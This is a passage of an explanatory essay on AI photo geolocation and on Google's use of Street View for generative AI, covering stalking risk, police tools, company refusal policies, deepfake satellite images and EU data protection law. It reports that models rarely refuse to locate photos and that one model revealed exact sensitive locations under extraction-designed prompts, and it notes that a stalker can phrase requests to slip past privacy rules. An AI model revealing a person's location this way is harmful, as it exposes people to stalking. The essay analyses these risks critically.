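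Investigators were locating pictures by hand long before AI could help. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based largely on videos of killings posted on social media. Bellingcat later located one of the killings by comparing the video with satellite images. Geolocation can also help find missing people. TraffickCam, an American app, collects travellers' photos of hotel rooms so that investigators can match them to pictures of trafficking victims.

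AI speeds up the search for a photograph's location, but its answers still need checking. Willison (2025) quotes Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, who compared the change to "the difference between a hand whisk and an electric whisk". Postma and Ramalho warn that mistakes matter most in war, where armies use geolocation to choose targets and a wrong answer can kill people. The ranking of tools also changes quickly. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reprints Bellingcat's results from August 2025, when Google's AI Mode overtook the OpenAI model that had ranked first two months earlier.

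Police forces have begun to buy specialised tools. Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reports that Raven, formerly GeoSpy, can match a photo of a room to a particular home, apparently using listings on property and holiday rental sites. The Los Angeles police and the Miami-Dade sheriff's office have bought access. The tool could help police find a kidnapped child quickly. It also gets around the protection that courts gave people against Street View, which was based on what a passer-by could see. A passer-by can't see a back bedroom, but an old sales listing may show it, even if the house front is blurred on Street View.

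The same ability can help a stalker, because a photo shared with friends can reveal the neighbourhood where someone lives. Shi and colleagues cite an official estimate that 2.7 million people in the United States were victims of stalking with technology in 2019. That figure covers every kind of technology, and no source here counts cases that involved AI geolocation. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in February 2026, lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and a chilling effect on protest as further risks. It also notes that most people don't know that widely available tools can work out where a photo was taken.

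Accuracy on single photos probably understates the risk to someone who posts often. If each photo independently had a 26% chance of revealing its location to within a kilometre, ten photos from the same neighbourhood would give a 95% chance that at least one did. The real figure is lower, because pictures of one area tend to share clues, and whoever is looking would still have to pick out the right answer. Captions increase the risk. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) found that models struggled with Korean images without captions, but the best ones placed more than 45% within a kilometre when given a revealing caption.

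Errors also matter more for investigators than for stalkers. An investigator who publishes the wrong street may accuse the wrong people, so she has to confirm every answer. A stalker often already knows the victim's city, and a wrong guess only wastes a trip. Current tools are good at identifying neighbourhoods but unreliable for exact spots, and this therefore limits investigators more than it protects victims.

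### What companies refuse

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began sharing examples of photos whose locations OpenAI's new models, o3 and o4-mini, had identified. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, tries to stop them from identifying private individuals in images, and acts against abuse. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* says the refusals cover data about individuals even if the data is publicly available.

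The journalist Kelsey Piper objected that a stalker could get everything he needed under these rules without asking for anything they call private. Her example was a photo of a beach that showed only sand, waves and a cloudy sky. A question about the beach's location need not mention anyone, but the answer may reveal where someone was.

In practice, models rarely refuse to locate photos. In Bellingcat's test, a commercial service called GeoSeer declined four of the 52 photos as unsuitable, and a Mistral model declined one, citing a lack of information. Anthropic's new classifiers, programs that detect and block misuse, target requests about weapons development. The company doesn't describe a similar block for locating photos.

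Refusing every request would also block legitimate uses. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* therefore uses Nissenbaum's theory to test whether models give the level of detail that people consider appropriate for each picture. Naming a famous casino in Las Vegas is harmless, for example, but naming the site of a protest could expose the people in the photo. The best model, o3, matched people's judgement only 49.7% of the time, and GPT-5 revealed too much 47.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the exact location in 95.6% of sensitive cases when prompts were designed to extract it.

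Better training could probably improve on those 2025 results. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity often indicates the appropriate level of detail even when its answer reveals more. The researchers used that signal to adjust the answers of four models, with little loss of general ability. But a picture doesn't show who is asking where it was taken, and under Nissenbaum's theory the recipient matters as much as the content. The beach photo looks the same whether its owner or her former partner uploads it.

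Company rules also don't bind people who run a model themselves. Chuzhoy and colleagues published their code but withheld the trained model because of the risk of stalking and surveillance. Others have released theirs. According to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*, the open-source GeoVista came close to the best commercial models of 2025. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, placed 16.7% of Anthropic's photos within a kilometre, nearly as many as Anthropic's Opus 5. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that such models are hard to regulate because they are widely available and have many other uses.

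People can also protect a photo before they post it. Shi and colleagues built a tool that changes a few small details so that the picture seems to come from somewhere else. It cut the share of photos that Gemini 3 Flash placed within a kilometre of the true location from 25.7% to 3.8%, for about six cents a photo. Removing the details that reveal the location worked much less well against GPT-5-mini, the other model they tested. However, the tool's altered pictures contain false evidence about where they were taken, which could later mislead an investigator.

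## What changes when the archive feeds generative AI?

Google says in its Street View imagery policy that it uses the pictures "to train and prompt" its generative AI models. It names Gemini, its general-purpose model; Nano Banana, which generates images; and Veo, which generates video. Unlike training, prompting with a picture affects only one output. But the model works directly from that picture, so a recognisable house can appear in an invented scene.

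### Two pages with different promises

Google's two descriptions of its safeguards don't quite match. In the policy, as of 24 November 2026, it says that software blurs faces and number plates in all its own imagery, and that pictures used for prompting get extra filtering, "for example removing full bodies and vehicles". On its page about how it collects images, as of 15 May 2026, Google calls the archive "training and input data" and says it applies both blurring and "AI removal of people and vehicles" before "these generative uses".

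| | Street View policy | Page on collecting images |
|---|---|---|
| Faces and number plates | Software blurs them | Software blurs them before generative uses |
| Bodies and vehicles in training pictures | No mention | Software removes them, on the most natural reading |
| Bodies and vehicles in prompting pictures | Software removes them | Software removes them |
| Prompting after a new blur request | Google stops using the picture | No mention |
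| Generated images that already exist | The request doesn't affect them | No mention |
| Models Google has already trained | No mention | No mention |

The policy is more specific than the other page, so it is safer to assume that training pictures keep their pedestrians, with the faces blurred. Google would have a reason to keep them, since a model trained only on empty streets would be bad at drawing busy ones. But if it does keep them, Google does less than is promised on the other page.

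The policy also doesn't cover how a blur request affects training. Google promises to apply a new blur to "all copies of the published Street View image", so a model trained later on the published picture should get the blurred version. A model trained earlier keeps whatever it learned unless Google retrains it. Retraining would be disproportionate for one picture among billions, unless the model has memorised that picture well enough to reproduce it. Google doesn't explain in the policy how it prevents this.

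The promise about prompting covers only new requests. Someone whose home Google blurred in 2015 can't tell from the policy whether images of it are also excluded. If they aren't, a model using them might replace the blur with an invented house at that person's address.

People also cannot keep a home visible on the map but out of the AI tools. The only way to stop the prompting is to ask for a blur, which is permanent and visible to everyone. Google gives account holders a better choice over the pictures and other media they upload to its search engine. It began training AI on these uploads in July 2026, but *Google now uses your uploaded search media to train AI* (Bonk, 2026) explains that users can opt out in their settings. Someone who uploads a photo of her own front door can therefore refuse the training and keep using the service, but she has no such setting for a photo of the same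 door taken by a Google car.

### When the wording changed

A copy of Google's Street View policy from 25 November 2024 has a short section headed "Blurring", on protecting people "when Street View imagery is published to Google Maps", and doesn't mention AI. By 4 August 2026 Google had replaced that section with a longer one on privacy, blurring and AI. The copies are from Google's Chinese and Indian sites, which may not have changed on the same day. Google probably made the change in spring 2026, though this is a guess. Its page on collecting images already mentioned AI in May 2026, a few weeks after it announced its first product of this kind, and the policy's reference to helping "users and partners" re-imagine real scenes fits that product well.

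The date of the wording doesn't show when training began, and Google doesn't give that date. The wording doesn't exclude older pictures, so the policy seems to apply to everything since 2007. Google was interested in making new images from the archive before the notice appeared. Engadget's *Apple will use its street view Maps photos to train AI models* (2025) mentions that in 2017 two Google researchers used Street View pictures to build a system that produced professional-looking photographs.

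### From a driveway to a film set

Google announced Maps Imagery Grounding on 22 April 2026, according to Geo Week News (2026). Grounding means tying a model's output to real data, in this case pictures of a particular place. Google's *Three new ways to build with real-world imagery and AI* (2026) gives the example of a film studio that wants to see a scene before sending out scouts. A user types a request for a futuristic spaceship hovering in front of the Washington Square Arch in New York, switches on grounding in the settings of Google's AI platform for businesses, and gets a picture in seconds. Veo can then animate it. The advertising group WPP was testing the tool for its clients' campaigns.

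At launch the tool covered only places in the United States, and only customers whom Google had approved could use it.

An ordinary address is a harder case than the Washington Square Arch, where nobody lives, and Geo Week News reports that users can ask for a scene at one. Suppose a Street View car passes a brick house in Cleveland while the owner is lifting shopping out of her car. Software blurs her face and number plate if it detects them, and Google publishes the panorama some months later.

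Google may then use the picture for training, along with a vast number of others. Google does not notify the woman, and under the policy's wording the picture may still show her in her driveway when Google trains a model on it.

A year later, an advertising agency asks for an image of a delivery truck getting through a snowed-in street at her address. Google's system finds imagery of the place, and its filter removes the woman and her car. The software presumably fills the gaps with plausible driveway and wall. The model then receives the filtered picture and the agency's text, and returns an image of her house under a metre of snow.

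If she sees the advert and asks Google to blur the house, Google will stop using that picture for prompting, but the agency can keep the image it has. Aerial images of her house may also remain available to the tool. It uses both aerial and street-level imagery, according to Google's *Resources for AI*, and Google's promise about blur requests mentions only Street View.

In this example, the filter protects the woman quite well from being recognised by a neighbour, because it removes her coat and dog. It doesn't protect her as a householder, because the agency needs the houses in the street. Showing her street in a snowstorm does her no harm, but another customer might want to use it in a film about a drug gang.

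### Worlds that start from a real street

On 19 May 2026 Google connected Street View to Genie, its world model. A world model generates an environment that a person or software agent can move through, producing each new view in response to the last move. *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) explains that users tap a map pin to choose a place, optionally pick a style such as "Stone Age", and describe a character. Genie then builds a world starting from Street View, through Maps Imagery Grounding. Google's examples are a dive around a submerged Golden Gate Bridge and the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas as they might have looked in the 1920s. This feature also began with places in the United States, with more to follow.

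The results are still rough. A world lasts about a minute and offers little to interact with, according to heise online's *Google's 3D world generator now creates real places from Street View* (2026), and access requires a $200-a-month subscription. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* (2026) describes tests by Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google product manager, who drove a racing car down the Las Vegas Strip and walked through the White House using Street View's indoor pictures. The Decoder noticed soft textures, unstable shapes and surreal transitions. Only the starting location is tied to real imagery, so Genie presumably has to make up more as a player walks further from it.

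Google's larger aim is to train machines in generated worlds. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent that learns to act in virtual environments, already trains in worlds generated by Genie. Waymo, the self-driving car company that belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, uses Genie to simulate road scenes. Its developers can simulate a skidding truck or a child running into the road as often as they want, without endangering anybody.

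Google hasn't said that Waymo's simulations consist of Street View pictures. According to Rivas and colleagues, Genie had already helped Waymo before the link to Street View existed. The Decoder points out that the link now allows such training to start from specific real locations. It is unclear how much that would help, because Waymo's engineers would want a simulated junction to match the real one beyond the first view, and they would have to put back the cars and pedestrians that the filter removes.

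Driving simulation seems the easiest of these uses for the people in the pictures to accept. It concerns roads rather than homes, the scenes needn't be published, and safer cars would benefit residents of the photographed streets much more than an advert or a game would.

### Apple's starting date

Apple decided to train AI models on its street-level imagery in March 2025. According to a company disclosure quoted by Engadget, Apple uses blurred pictures from Look Around, its equivalent of Street View, to train models for "image recognition, creation, and enhancement". Apple already used the pictures to improve its maps and its blurring software. It didn't answer Engadget's questions about the change.

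The main difference between Apple and Google is that Apple applies the new use only to pictures from surveys that began in or after March 2025. Apple also lists the regions it plans to survey by car and on foot, and when. A resident could in principle learn that a car was coming and that Apple would use its pictures for AI, and could move her own car or stay indoors. Hardly anybody reads such a list, but Apple at least stated the purpose before it took the pictures.

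Apple describes training, not a tool that rebuilds a chosen address, and doesn't mention removing whole bodies. Google therefore has the stronger filter for images used as prompts, though Apple gave better notice.

### The Google Earth button

Generated pictures of real places can also do harm when privacy isn't at stake. On 30 July 2026 Google added a "create image" tool to Google Earth, and withdrew it the next day. The tool combined the image generator Nano Banana 2 with Google Earth's satellite, aerial and 3D data, and didn't use Street View. While it was available, journalists at the news agency AFP used it to make fake images that included a blast in Paris, an Iranian nuclear facility and a Syrian training camp run by Islamic State. The Straits Times published their report as *'Irresponsible': Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026).

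Google had presented the tool as a way to visualise history and draw up real estate plans. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* responds that somebody who can make a fake real estate plan in a minute can make a fake missile base just as fast. The false pictures came within hours. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer project that verifies pictures from wars, said that people were already using the tool to invent military positions and relabel buildings as schools. Its suggestion that spreading false information might be the tool's only practical use goes too far, since an architect or a history teacher could use it.

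Google answered that every image carried an invisible digital watermark. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* (2026) also reports Google saying that the images never appeared in the main version of Google Earth, where other people would have seen them. Both may be true, but neither helps someone who sees a screenshot on social media and doesn't think to check for a watermark. Google has long held its users to a stricter standard, and its usage guidelines forbid them to significantly alter Google Earth imagery without making clear that the result is a simulation, a projection or fiction.

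The same problem applies to street-level imagery, and may be worse there. Investigators often check a photograph by comparing its background with Street View. If somebody uses a Street View image to generate a fake explosion, the shop signs, windows and lamp posts may all match, so the comparison would seem to confirm the fake. Google limited Maps Imagery Grounding to approved customers at launch, and Genie's worlds are too short and unstable to fool anyone. If Google opens the grounding tool to everyone, a visible label on each picture would protect the public better than an invisible one.

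### Did people who accepted a map accept this?

Google never asked the people in its pictures for consent, so the dispute is over which uses they could have expected and which they accepted by not objecting. In 2010, German householders had to decide whether strangers should be able to see their homes on a map. The 97% who did not object had no reason to consider software that could generate a picture of their home in a flood. In 2012, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that people must be able to tell what a picture is for when it is taken, and nobody had announced that these pictures might be used to generate images.

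Google can reply that Street View has had more than one purpose almost from the start. By 2008 the company was using the images to read road signs and house numbers, and few residents complained. The 2024 version of its policy gave the imagery's purpose as helping users to "preview and explore places", and a generated scene of a real street arguably does that too. But a purpose broad enough to include a generated scene of a spaceship over Manhattan hardly limits how the images are used, and the European rule of purpose limitation requires a specific purpose.

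Training and prompting come out differently on the factors that decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one.

| What the company must consider | Training a general image model | Generating a scene at a chosen address |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Weak, since most of the model's uses have nothing to do with maps | Somewhat closer, since the user asks for a place, but the result is not a record of it |
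| What people expected | For pictures from before the notice, nothing of the kind | The same |
| Nature of the data | Mostly harmless; sensitive near clinics and shelters | Mostly harmless once people are gone, but the home remains |
| Consequences for the person | Tiny unless the model reproduces the picture, but permanent | Usually none, though a false picture of a recognisable home can embarrass or endanger somebody |
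| Safeguards | Blurred faces and plates; removal of bodies uncertain | Blurring, removal of bodies and vehicles, exclusion after a new blur request |

For pictures taken before Google changed its wording, the link between the original and new uses and people's expectations both count against Google, so its case rests on the safeguards and the small effect on each person. Its case is stronger for pictures taken since, if people had a realistic chance of seeing the notice. Using only pictures taken after a set date, as Apple does, would remove most of the difficulty, but it would exclude nearly two decades of pictures that no competitor can collect now.

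Filtering could also take some of Google's pictures outside data protection law, if they count as anonymous. The case for anonymity is good for pedestrians and drivers, since the filter removes faces, bodies, plates and cars, but it is weaker for residents. In a 2010 ruling on a local photo map, a Cologne court treated a building's picture and address together as personal data about the people living there, and Maps Imagery Grounding connects pictures with places. The filter will also miss some people, and Google doesn't seem to have published its error rate.

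If Google's filter can remove people before prompting, it could also remove them before training. This matters because a company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that it needs the personal data. Google might answer that its models have to learn what people in a street look like. That seems right for a driving simulator, but an image generator could probably learn this from pictures of people who had agreed to appear in them.

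### What regulators have done

On 7 July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* and opened them for public comment. They cover companies that copy personal data from the internet to train generative models. Under the draft, these companies must respect purpose limitation, tell people what they are doing as far as practicable, and collect no more data than they need. They should use synthetic data instead where they can. Companies that rely on legitimate interest can strengthen their case by filtering out certain kinds of data, making it easier for people to use their rights, and limiting how much a model memorises and repeats.

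These measures would suit Street View, but the draft probably doesn't apply to it. The board limits the guidance to data that a company scrapes from outside sources and excludes a company's "own personal data". Google took most of its pictures with its own cars. Oddly, the guidance would therefore apply to a start-up that copied Street View to train a model, but not to Google when it trains on the same pictures. The board adds that data protection law still governs the cases it leaves out, so Google gains no exemption. But Google has no specific instructions to follow, and residents have no specific guidance to cite.

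The draft is still a fair indication of how the authorities think. It also covers sensitive data, such as health information, which companies generally may not process without a special legal ground. A picture of somebody leaving a clinic could count as sensitive data. The board suggests that a ruling by the EU's highest court may help a developer who collects such data only incidentally and takes steps to prevent its collection and spread. Google could take such a step by keeping all pictures near clinics and shelters out of training, since its map already labels many of these places.

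The board's earlier opinion on AI models, from December 2024, is relevant to the models Google has already trained. Under it, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, by deliberate attack or ordinary use, is insignificant. If Google's models pass that test, a resident has no claim against the models themselves, though she could still complain about the training. If one of them could reproduce her driveway, the law would still apply to that model.

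No data protection authority appears to have acted publicly against the use of Street View for generative AI. The most recent official statement on the service came from Saxony-Anhalt's data protection commissioner on 13 August 2026, nine days after the date of the copy of the policy that mentions AI. She explained the new proof of address for blurring a house and warned applicants not to send more personal details than necessary. She didn't mention AI training, although a blur request is now also the only way to keep a picture from being used in prompting.

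Officials may have dealt with the matter privately. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the EU's supervision of many large technology companies, including Google, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how staff discuss AI products with companies before launch, in a voluntary process separate from formal inquiries. These talks can change a product before it harms anybody, which a fine can't do. But residents don't take part, and the Wi-Fi recordings came to light in 2010 because a regulator insisted on seeing the stored data.
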